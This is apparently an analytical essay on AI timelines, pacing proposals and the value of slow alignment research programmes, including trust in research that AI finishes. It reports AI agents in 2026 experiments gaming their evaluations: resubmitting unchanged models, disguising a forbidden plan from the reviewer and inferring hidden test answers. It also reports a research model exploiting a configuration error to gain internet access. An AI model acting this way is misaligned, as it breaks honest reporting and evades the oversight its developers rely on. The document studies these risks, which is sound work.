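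MIRI's leaders said they made the change because they had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope that governments would act. Politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than MIRI's leaders expected. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities and thought research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term.

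Short timelines alone can't explain the decision. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate for AGI was nine years away. With Greenblatt's log-spread around that median, the 15-year programme would have about a one-in-three chance of finishing in time. For the chance to be as low as 5 percent, the research would need a median completion time of almost 70 years, or a high chance of never succeeding. MIRI must therefore have thought alignment was extremely hard, as its leaders have said. People who share its timelines but think the problem is easier have less reason to give up on research.

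MIRI (2024) wrote that without an international government effort to suspend the most advanced AI research, an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely. MIRI wants a long halt, and Stewart, who writes its newsletter, described an agreement to brake "for a very long time". Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, think people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human minds first, for instance through whole-brain emulation, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

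MIRI has kept to this course. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which would halt dangerous advances but keep today's safe applications available. By June 2026 the team had written six more papers, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). A memo that MIRI updated in October collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures that suggest a willingness to cooperate.

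### Calls to slow down in 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as influencing when AI above a given level of ability gets built. A pause, by contrast, would stop development altogether.

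Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined them in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because AI was then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now considers current models an excellent source of evidence about what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

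On this argument, delay is most useful when researchers have powerful AI to study but no AI that could yet do irreparable harm. The timing matters a great deal for tests on language models, but for mapping a brain or looking for the right concepts, a year gained in 2023 would have been just as useful as one gained in 2027.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It tightened its security and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company paused for this security work, not to give alignment research time to catch up.

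Anthropic went further on 30 November, moving the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue, and that the company may wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains each leading model before using that model to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

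Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But Anthropic's October share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, which makes it more believable that the company moved something.

### What these measures are worth

A short delay to one stage of AI development postpones dangerous abilities by much less than the length of the delay, because the company's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported an estimate from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model that delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A waiting period has a larger effect, because it slows each round of AI improving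 AI.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. In their example, a company spends 64 percent this way. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of self-improvement by about a year.

The table converts these delays into gains for the 15-year programme, assuming the whole forecast shifts later by the modelled delay. For the waiting periods, that is the delay to TED-AI. The last row is for comparison, since nobody has modelled it in the same way.

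| Measure | Delay to the deadline | Added to the programme's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Under 0.02 points |
| 14-day wait after each model | About 4 weeks | 0.2 points |
| 60 to 90-day wait after each model | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.6 to 0.9 points |
| 15 percent cap on computing power | About 1 year | 2 points |
| Amodei's "year or two", at two years | 2 years | 5 points |
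| International halt | 10 years | 27 points (Ord), 36 points (Greenblatt) |

These gains are probably too high for anyone who accepts the shorter November forecasts. If the median deadline is 18 months away, with Greenblatt's log-spread, the 15-year programme has about a 3 percent chance of finishing in time. Delaying AI development by a year raises that to 4 percent.

The estimates also depend on what other countries do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without American models and methods to learn from. So if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones probably would too, at least somewhat. A delay of about a year is therefore plausible without a treaty, but a ten-year delay is hardly plausible.

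### How long a delay each programme needs

A one-year delay in AI development helps short projects more than long ones. Under Greenblatt's forecast, it raises the chance of finishing in time by 11 percentage points for a project with a median completion time of two years, 2 points for the 15-year programme, and about a third of a point for a human brain emulation expected in 2068. The table uses a log-spread of 0.6 for all the programmes and counts from mid-2026.

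| Programme | Chance without delay (Greenblatt) | After 1 year | After 10 years | Delay needed for even odds (Greenblatt) | Delay needed for even odds (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year project, such as a verified firewall | 76% | 87% | Over 99% | None | None |
| 15-year programme | 18% | 20% | 54% | 9 years | 2.5 years |
| Emulation, median 2048 | 11% | 12% | 33% | 16 years | 8 years |
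| Emulation, median 2068 | 4% | 4% | 10% | 35 years | 25 years |

One extra year would raise the value of both the two-year project and the 15-year programme by roughly an eighth to a seventh, so a funder who expects a one-year slowdown has little reason to move money from one to the other. Ten extra years would triple the value of the 15-year programme but raise the two-year project's by less than a third, so only a long halt gives a funder good reason to favour slow research.

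Delaying AI does little for emulation unless the delay lasts decades. If emulation arrives in 2068, a ten-year delay would still leave it only a 10 percent chance of being in time, and Schons's warnings about his own schedule make 2068 at least as reasonable a guess as 2048. The need for such a long delay is also a problem for MIRI's plan to enhance people first. A commenter on Soares's note thought that highly enhanced adults were possible in about 30 years, since even if embryo enhancement succeeded, the children would have to grow up. For them to arrive in time, a treaty would have to last through seven or eight American presidential terms. According to djbinder's memo, emulation would improve safety only if governments agreed to a moratorium of this kind.

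Research on brain-like AI could benefit from a slowdown, even though the 2026 proposals apply mainly to companies that train very large models. Suppose these measures halved the yearly chance that language models become transformative, from 14 to 7 percent, but left the chance for brain-like AI at 6 percent. The chance that Byrnes's work is in time for brain-like AI would then rise from 6 to about 13 percent, partly because brain-like AI would be more likely to come first. The slowdown would help the world less than it would help the value of his research, since a cap on large training runs might miss a small team that had found the brain's algorithm.

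### A year or two, or several decades?

Amodei expects a year or two to help a lot because he thinks careful engineering can make the risks very small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he again rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz thinks good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's AI, but that even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate for the AI that is coming.

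Lifland doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping with the research. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown lasting many years. Larsen and Dean likewise call the year their cap would gain "most likely insufficient", and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

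Researchers at Amodei's company have been less hopeful than he is. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog said a definitive solution could easily take many years and was unlikely to come in time. The essay *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, and whether Anthropic is prepared for a pause of more than 10 years if it does.

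Most of this disagreement is about how much of the remaining work has to be done in sequence. If alignment mostly needs experiments on current models, many people can work on it at once, and an extra year or two might be enough to finish several projects that would otherwise be late. If it needs new concepts that take decades to develop, the same year or two adds about 5 points to the 15-year programme's chance of arriving in time and almost nothing to the chance for an emulation. Both a short and a long slowdown would need the embedded evaluators and disclosures that Amodei and the AI Futures Project propose, because no government could enforce either slowdown without knowing what the companies were doing.

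## What is a result worth if it comes after the deadline?

Even with a one-year slowdown, most slow programmes would probably miss the deadline, so their value depends largely on how useful a late result would be. The table shows how much of its full value the 15-year programme keeps, for several guesses at the residual value of a late result. The last column uses the shorter November forecasts, in which the median deadline is 18 months away.

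| Residual value of a late result | Value kept (Ord) | Value kept (Greenblatt) | Value kept (18-month median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| 5% | 47% | 22% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% | 26% | 13% |
| 25% | 58% | 38% | 27% |
| 50% | 72% | 59% | 52% |

On Ord's forecast, the programme is worth about an eighth more if a late result keeps 10 percent of its value than if it keeps none. With an 18-month median, it is worth four times as much, and about three quarters of that worth comes from cases in which the research is late. The value of a late result therefore matters more the shorter someone's timelines are.

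If the deadline is the point of no return, a late result is worth almost nothing. But many forecasts, including Greenblatt's, are for earlier events such as the full automation of AI research, after which people may still have time to finish and apply the work. A funder can account for that time by setting a later deadline or by giving late results some value, but doing both would count it twice.

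### Handing unfinished research to AI

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that if people have partly developed an alignment research agenda, they can direct AI able to do such research to continue it. Otherwise they have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. He therefore thinks it can be reasonable to work on problems that people have no hope of solving for decades, and to get as far as possible in the years or months before AI takes off.

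His main examples are decision theory and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they pursue goals. He contrasts them with interpretability, which examines how AI models work internally, and AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a misaligned AI. Interpretability and control could plausibly be useful soon without any help from future AI.

Earlier human research might leave AI researchers with less to do, or it might point them in a useful direction. The first benefit is probably smaller. Suppose people have done five years of the 15-year programme when AI researchers take over, and one year remains before the point of no return. If the AI works eight times as fast as people, the remaining ten years of research take it 15 months, which is too long. If it works 20 times as fast, it could do the whole programme in nine months without any human work. The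 five-year head start determines whether the programme finishes in time only if the AI is between 10 and 15 times as fast as people.

Data that takes years to collect is an exception. One commenter compared Nesov's point to research on ageing, where much of the work is following slow processes, and AI can't gather twenty years of observations in a month. Long recordings of living brains might be valuable to emulation researchers for the same reason, although emulation would still take about a year after AGI and might have few uses by then.

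Pointing the AI at a problem is worth more than giving it a head start if it would otherwise never attempt the problem. Kabir Kumar, another commenter, suggested that a more accurate title would say that long-horizon research is valuable under short timelines because it prompts future AI. In that case, researchers don't need to complete as much of the theory as they can. Someone else in the discussion thought the most important things to hand over were a way to check whether an approach works and evidence about whether it can work at all.

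### Who would put AI to work on it?

Nikola Jurkovic replied that AI researchers would have to pursue the agenda, and that the leaders of AI companies, or AI systems they defer to, would decide whether that happened. If those leaders don't respect a line of research, it will probably get no AI labour, and the human work on it will have achieved nothing. The AI might recognise the research's value and persuade the leaders, but Jurkovic didn't rely on that.

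Jurkovic concluded that researchers should work on their credibility and on a widely accepted explanation of how their agenda would help. They should also build good relations with AI companies, which may hire people to supervise AI agents that are good at engineering but not yet at managing research. Jurkovic also concluded that engineering-heavy projects can wait until AI makes engineering much easier.

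John Wentworth, whose yearly research plans came up earlier, thought company leaders would hardly matter because no company had kept a large lead for long. If one company kept selling access to a model close to the best, outside researchers could use it on whatever agenda they liked, as they already do. He thought outside researchers should therefore learn to use AI researchers well instead of trying to win over companies.

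Lucas Teixeira objected that AI companies hold the computing power. He expected that once AI can automate research, they would use much more of that power on their own projects than they sell to the public. Alignment research outside these companies might then go faster than it does now and still arrive too late, if the work that makes AI more capable speeds up even more. Wentworth answered that several companies have plenty of computing power and only one needs to sell access. He also doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold back alignment research.

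Thane Ruthenis then suggested reasons every leading company might stop selling its best models. If a model were very useful for cyberattacks, offering it could bring lawsuits and political pressure. If it could run a business by itself, the company might earn more by starting businesses than by selling access. Companies might also sell only to large customers whose identities they had verified. And if AI progress sped up, a model 90 days behind the best could be as inferior to it as GPT-2 was to GPT-4, which OpenAI released four years later.

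The 2026 evidence mostly supports Wentworth on cost. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine AI agents on an alignment problem for five days for about $18,000 in total, which many outside groups could afford. Theoretical work might need even less computing power. Ruthenis has some support on access, since OpenAI's mathematical results in August came from a model it hadn't yet released. But delaying a release restricts access much less than ending public sales would.

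Agent foundations and Byrnes's work on reward functions would gain most if Wentworth is right, because a few outsiders with a good AI model and no laboratory could continue either. Emulation would gain least, because it also requires a room full of microscopes.

### Does lateness cut the value by a factor of ten?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie agreed that a future AI researcher would be better off with a half-finished paper on decision theory than with nothing, but asked how much better, and what other work it would displace. He guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Time spent on deep theory could instead go to policy or to making present systems safer, and he was very sceptical that theory was the better use.

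He also suggested that if today's work on agent foundations is fundamentally flawed, passing it on could entrench bad ideas, and future AI might do better with less guidance of higher quality. He pointed out that people who have invested in long-horizon theory have a motive to believe an argument for continuing it.

Nobody in the exchange broke the factor of ten into parts, but it's easy to see how one might arrive at it:

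residual value = chance that AI works on the agenda × chance that it finishes in time × chance that people can trust the result × chance that AI wouldn't have got there without the agenda

If the first three probabilities are 50 percent and the last is 80 percent, the residual value is 10 percent. These guesses are fairly generous, so 10 percent is not pessimistic. If the chance that people could trust the result were 10 percent instead of 50, the residual value would fall to 2 percent.

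In the toy case, a residual value of 10 percent raises the long shot from 15 to 18.5, still well below the short project's 27. Late research can have value, as Nesov argues, even if a funder should usually prefer something else, as Segerie argues.

### What AI did with human directions in 2026

Wen and Qiu's team, which included researchers at Anthropic, tested something close to Nesov's claim. Their agents had to train a strong AI model using only the judgements of a weaker one, a setup that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

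Each of the nine agents started with a short, vague suggestion of a different direction. A second team of nine started without any, progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score, because most of its agents soon converged on a few ideas. Human direction clearly helped, but in preliminary tests the agents did much worse when given a pool of detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance. Several directions that the researchers had expected to fail also succeeded. Wen and colleagues wonder whether this kind of research needs good taste or just variety.

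If a variety of research directions is enough, a funder could get most of the benefit by paying people to list unusual ones, which takes weeks instead of decades. But those people have to know enough to make the list, and for a subject like agent foundations that knowledge may come only from years of work.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception, in small language models. Thirty runs started from an experienced human researcher's idea and 30 did not, and the two groups did about equally well. This is weaker evidence against Nesov's argument than it seems, because all 60 runs began with a survey of the human literature. When the team removed that survey in a single run on flattery, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap between the model's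 original safety score and a perfect one, compared with 29 percent in a run with the survey.

The agents also stayed close to published work. On flattery, 98 percent of their methods built on the same earlier approach. Published research may therefore steer AI even if nobody deliberately hands over an agenda, which supports Nesov's argument. It also makes Segerie's worry more realistic, since a popular but mistaken approach could steer the AI just as strongly.

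Both experiments used problems with a numerical score, so the agents could try hundreds of methods and keep the best. Agent foundations has no such score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions without one. The researchers gave an agent the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of access to a leading model for each. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

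The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed approaches very similar to the researchers' own, so they didn't lack direction. But they tested these approaches on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as findings, and dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A second model, tried on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

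The result suggests that in mid-2026 AI couldn't have finished an agenda like Nesov's, however clearly people described it. But two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and better models have come out since. Nesov's argument is about more capable AI, so it still holds if AI becomes good at open-ended research some time before it becomes too dangerous to use. If both happen at almost the same time, there may be no AI that is both able to finish the agenda and safe enough to use.

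### Can people trust research that AI finishes?

One critic in the discussion of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* objected that the AI doing the research would be misaligned, and that AI was becoming harder to correct as it became more powerful. Kumar similarly objected that the argument assumes AI capable of such research won't pursue its own goals. Someone replied that such AI needn't pursue its own goals, since current AI doesn't.

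Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI could mislead people even if it isn't trying to. They separate crisp tasks, where experts can reliably tell whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding whether an experiment on a weak model is evidence about a much stronger one is fuzzy, and human judgement about such questions is often wrong.

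AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss, because reviewers correct the others. It may also make mistakes that no person would, and produce far more research than anyone can read carefully. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment, an error might first show up in a powerful AI that developers wrongly believed was safe.

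The agents in the 2026 experiments sometimes tried to cheat. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, about 2.4 percent. Most of these resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, and others copied the test's format or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The team reported none of these methods. The weak-to-strong agents worked out some of the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. People could catch this because they knew what honest success looked like.

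Bowkis and colleagues also count choosing research directions among the tasks that are hard to supervise, which strengthens part of Nesov's case. If nobody can tell whether an AI has chosen a good agenda, an agenda that people developed and argued about for years beforehand is worth more.

The handover therefore works only if people can recognise a correct answer. Formal-methods research has the best test, proof checkers, although they can't show whether a specification is right. An emulated mouse can also be compared with a real one. Byrnes's programme is in a worse position, because an AI with a badly designed reward function might behave well until it was too powerful to correct. Agent foundations, Nesov's own example, is somewhere in between, because a checker can confirm its theorems but only people can judge whether its definitions describe the agents that matter.

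### If superintelligence comes long after AGI

David Manheim agreed with Nesov for a different reason. He argued that superintelligence could take a long time to arrive even if an early form of AGI comes soon, and that aligning the early form might not solve the problems of superintelligence. He thought people were treating the outcome they considered most likely as if it were certain, and so undervaluing research that would matter a great deal in other outcomes.

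If he is right, a programme can miss the date in Greenblatt's forecast and still finish before the AI it is meant for arrives. A five-year gap between automated AI research and the real deadline would raise the 15-year programme's chance of finishing in time from 18 to about 34 percent. A ten-year gap would raise it to 54 percent, just as a ten-year halt would. Even an unlikely gap improves the odds. Someone who sees a one-in-four chance of a ten-year gap, and otherwise expects none, should put the programme's chance at 27 percent.

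This argument works even if AI does none of the long-shot research, but it requires AI progress to slow down after AI starts doing research. Limits on computing power, slow experiments or a treaty could cause that. The poor results on open-ended questions are slight evidence for a gap, because they suggest that AI can take over the engineering years before the rest. The METR report and the forecasts that followed it point the other way. If the naive extrapolation from the present speed-up is right, the gap would last only months, and the 15-year programme would gain about as little from it as from a short pause.

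Research that applies to superintelligence gains most from a long gap, whether it concerns the theory of agents, reward functions or guarantees that don't depend on how the AI works inside. Work tied to today's language models gains least, since it will mostly be ready before the gap begins and may be obsolete by its end. Emulation would probably still be late after a ten-year gap or a ten-year halt.

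### Every generation of AI needs aligning

Even without a long gap, developers will probably build several generations of AI on the way to superintelligence, and they have to align each one. Bowkis and colleagues describe a common plan in which each generation helps people make the next one safe and estimate whether it is. A result that comes too late for the first generation could still help align the third.

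Suppose there are five generations, each with a 90 percent chance of going well without the result and a 98 percent chance with it. A single failure is a catastrophe that ends the sequence.

| Generations already built when the result arrives | Chance that all five go well | Residual value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% |
| One | 83% | 76% |
| Two | 76% | 55% |
| Three | 70% | 35% |
| Four | 64% | 17% |
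| All five | 59% | 0% |

These values are much higher than Segerie's tenth because the risk is spread evenly across the generations. If nearly all the danger came from the last generation, a result that missed the first four would keep almost all its value. If the first generation to automate research were the dangerous one, a result that missed it would be worth very little, since a misaligned AI would be helping to design its successors.

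Chen's team tried one step of such a plan. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, close to the 72 percent that the released version reached after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet had used the same audit to improve its data, and the audit covered only ten known problems. The early version had also already received some alignment training and was only slightly more capable than Sonnet. We can't tell from this result whether the step would work for a failure that nobody has thought to test for.

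This argument favours programmes whose results carry over from one generation to the next. A better reward function or proof tool could go into every later training run, and a method for checking AI-written research would help each generation to assess its successor. A trick that works on only one model would have to be found again for the next. The generations also have to be far enough apart for slow research to arrive between them. If AI companies built all five generations within 18 months, the 15-year programme would almost certainly arrive after the last one, and its value in the table would be zero.

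## Does research count for more if AI arrives late?

A slow programme usually finishes in time only if AI arrives late. The basic formula assigns a timely result the same value whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, but the value may depend on the date. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on alignment by then, so one more good result could make a large difference. If it arrives late, the same result may be one of many, though governments and companies may also be better prepared to use it.

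The leverage of an effort is how much good it does in worlds (possible futures) where AI arrives at a given time, apart from how likely those worlds are. To allow for leverage, a funder multiplies it by the probability of each arrival date and adds up the results:

expected value = sum over dates of (chance that AI arrives then × leverage of the effort then)

Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving before 2030 and an 80 percent chance of arriving later. One team builds safeguards that would lower the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, but only if AI arrives early. Another develops a theory that would lower it by 1 point, but only if AI arrives late. On average, the safeguards would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 point and the theory by 0.8, even though a late arrival is four times as likely.

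### Which work should come first?

Long before he published his forecast, Ord compared doing the same work early and late in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project. He thought the main reason to wait is that people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who prepares for a distant danger may study the wrong risk, or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway with better tools. He found it quite plausible that specific research done at the time would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

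Other work is worth more when done early. An hour spent persuading others to join a cause might lead to a hundred hours of their work later, and correcting a mistaken strategy helps more the sooner it happens. Ord thought such work could be worth ten times as much early. He recommended concentrating on it for the next decade and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards.

Ord made an exception for research that needs a lot of serial time, though this was the consideration he felt least sure about. The business examples he knew suggested starting a couple of years early at most, whereas Soares's example of alignment research contained pieces that each took 25 years. If Ord's examples are the better guide, a funder can wait until the form of dangerous AI becomes clearer and then fund the research, but if Soares is right, a funder who waits that long will probably be too late.

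Ord's advice also depended on the forecasts of the time. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. His own median forecast is now 2038, 12 years away, and the decade he wanted to spend on preparation is over.

### How an unlikely early arrival can matter more

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, quantified the case for preparing for early AI. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Almost everyone then considered the later period much more likely, but he argued that work on the earlier one might still be worth more, because far fewer people would have the chance to do it.

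His model uses a rule for problems of unknown difficulty. If nobody knows whether a problem needs ten researcher-years or ten thousand, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra researcher-year is then worth ten times as much if the total will be 100 as it is if the total will be 1,000. This gives

value of early work / value of later work = probability ratio × relevance ratio × crowding ratio

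The probability ratio is the chance of early AI divided by the chance of later AI. The relevance ratio compares how well present research fits the two cases, allowing for nearsightedness. The crowding ratio is the total work that later AI would receive divided by the total that early AI would receive.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate each ratio. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so work for early AI came out about three times as valuable.

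In a second model he assumed that research attracts more research, so that 1 percent more work today means 1 percent more at every later date. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done. His colleagues' median estimate was that later AI had received three times as much work as early AI. On this model, work for early AI was worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as work for later AI, so work for later AI was about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

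Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave widely different estimates. In the first model, multiplying the lowest answer to each question gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. He acknowledged that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

Ord now forecasts that AI is about as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the following 50 years. That would raise the probability ratio from 0.22 to about 1 and the results of the two models to 15 and 3, so both would favor early work. The other ratios have probably changed too, since many more people now work on the AI systems that could arrive soon.

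A reader of Ord's essay objected that early researchers solve the easiest problems and leave harder ones for those who follow, so their extra contribution comes partly at the expense of later researchers. This objection applies here too. It is a good reason to discount early research if the later researchers get to work on the problems left to them, but most of them never will if AI arrives in ten years.

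The model doesn't fit slow research well. An extra researcher-year on a programme that can't finish within ten years achieves nothing if AI arrives in ten, however few people are working on the problem. Cotton-Barratt's result therefore raises the value of short projects that compete with a long shot for money, but doesn't make the long shot more valuable if AI arrives early.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, he suggested shorter projects: studying the designs most likely to produce AI, developing ways to contain it, and collecting good data about human values. He thought all of these could prove useless but were worth trying.

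### Greenblatt's case for short timelines

Greenblatt also thinks most people should focus on the case where AI arrives early, partly because few people are working on the problem now. If AI arrives later, world leaders may be attending to the problem by then, and current projects will have had time to produce results.

He adds that it's easier to aim work at the near future. If AI arrives in two years, the companies that build it, their methods and the politicians in charge will probably be familiar. He also expects people to think more clearly about a concrete situation than about a distant one.

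Another of his reasons is that early AI is more dangerous. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI arrives soon, with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and an 80 percent chance that it arrives later, with a 5 percent risk. Early AI then contributes 6 percentage points to the total risk and later AI contributes 4. Someone who can remove a tenth of the risk in either case should work on early AI, even though it's much less likely.

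Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at long timelines is usually less useful if it arrives early. A critic doubted that planning for short timelines does little harm. AI companies can argue that because powerful AI is coming soon, they should be at the forefront to make it safe, and then use that argument to justify building it faster.

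Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large share of the work should go towards making the future better rather than just preventing disaster, and that this work has more leverage on long timelines. He disagreed with both claims but was very uncertain.

### How good is the future that research would save?

Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill develop that counterargument in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), published by a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They separate two ways to have an impact:

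takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of a future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

An alignment method mainly has takeover impact, while a law that stops a few people from using AI to seize power mainly has trajectory impact. The value of the future is measured from 0, after an AI takeover, to 1, the best achievable. If the future without a takeover would be worth 0.2, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth 0.002.

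Taylor and MacAskill considered three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They estimated the value of the future for each date, assuming that nearly all of that value depends on reaching a near-best future. Reaching one requires avoiding four kinds of failure, and each estimate below is conditional on avoiding the failures in the rows above it.

| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
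|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or cooperation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product, as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
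| Product, recalculated | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered diseases. Values are good enough if careful reflection would lead the people who hold them to the right ones. Reflection could fail if, for example, people permanently adopt values before thinking them through. People with different values could also fail to make deals that would benefit them all.

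The printed products imply that the future is worth 29 percent more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027 on Taylor's estimates, and 54 percent more on MacAskill's. Removing one percentage point of takeover risk in a 2035 world would therefore do as much good as removing about 1.3 to 1.5 points in a 2027 world.

The printed figure of 0.14 in Taylor's 2045 column appears to be an error, because the inputs multiply to 0.157. With the correction, Taylor's 2035 future is worth 75 percent more than the 2045 one, instead of 93 percent more. MacAskill's gap widens slightly, from 58 to 62 percent. The middle date is still the best for both authors.

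The middle date does best partly because two dangers move in opposite directions. Taylor thinks the chance that China gains a decisive advantage over all rivals rises from 10 percent if AI arrives in 2027 to 50 percent if it arrives in 2045, and that such an advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. Over the same range, the risk of a coup in a dominant United States falls from 22 to 7 percent. Together, these give a total risk of about 24 percent for 2027, 21 percent for 2035 and 27 percent for 2045, close to the risks implied by the table.

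Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the rows on values and on reflection, where both authors mostly guessed. If Taylor's 2027 column had the same numbers as the 2035 column in those two rows, the 2035 future would be worth only 4 percent more than the 2027 one. The authors acknowledge that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the best date. They had expected later dates to look better, but changed their minds after considering how much more influence China might have.

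A 15-year programme that starts in 2026 finishes in 2041, so the 2045 column is the most relevant. On the corrected figures, removing a point of takeover risk in a 2045 world is worth 57 to 62 percent as much as in a 2035 world, and 75 to 96 percent as much as in a 2027 world. These are small adjustments for a programme whose estimated value might be wrong by a factor of ten. How much risk an effort can remove at each date probably matters more.

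### Direct work, money and the quality of the future

Forethought concludes that work to reduce takeover risk has the most leverage if AI arrives in 2 to 10 years, but its advice depends on who is doing the work. It says researchers and policymakers who know the field and can start immediately should focus on the early end of that range. If AI comes soon, skilled people will probably be scarcer than money, so these people could plausibly remove enough extra risk in a world where AI arrives in 2027 to make up for that world's less valuable future.

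Funders should plan for AI arriving closer to 2035. It's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, because new organisations need time to grow and new researchers need training. If AI arrives later, progress may also be slower once AI does its own research. Funders could then pay for large numbers of human-level AIs to work on safety before more dangerous AI arrives.

None of this means that funders should save all their money. Cook and Corlouer estimated in 2022 that funders concerned about AI risk were together spending at most 3 percent of their capital a year. In some versions of their model, the best rate was as high as 35 percent. But in most cases the best schedule did only 5 to 15 percent better than spending just the interest.

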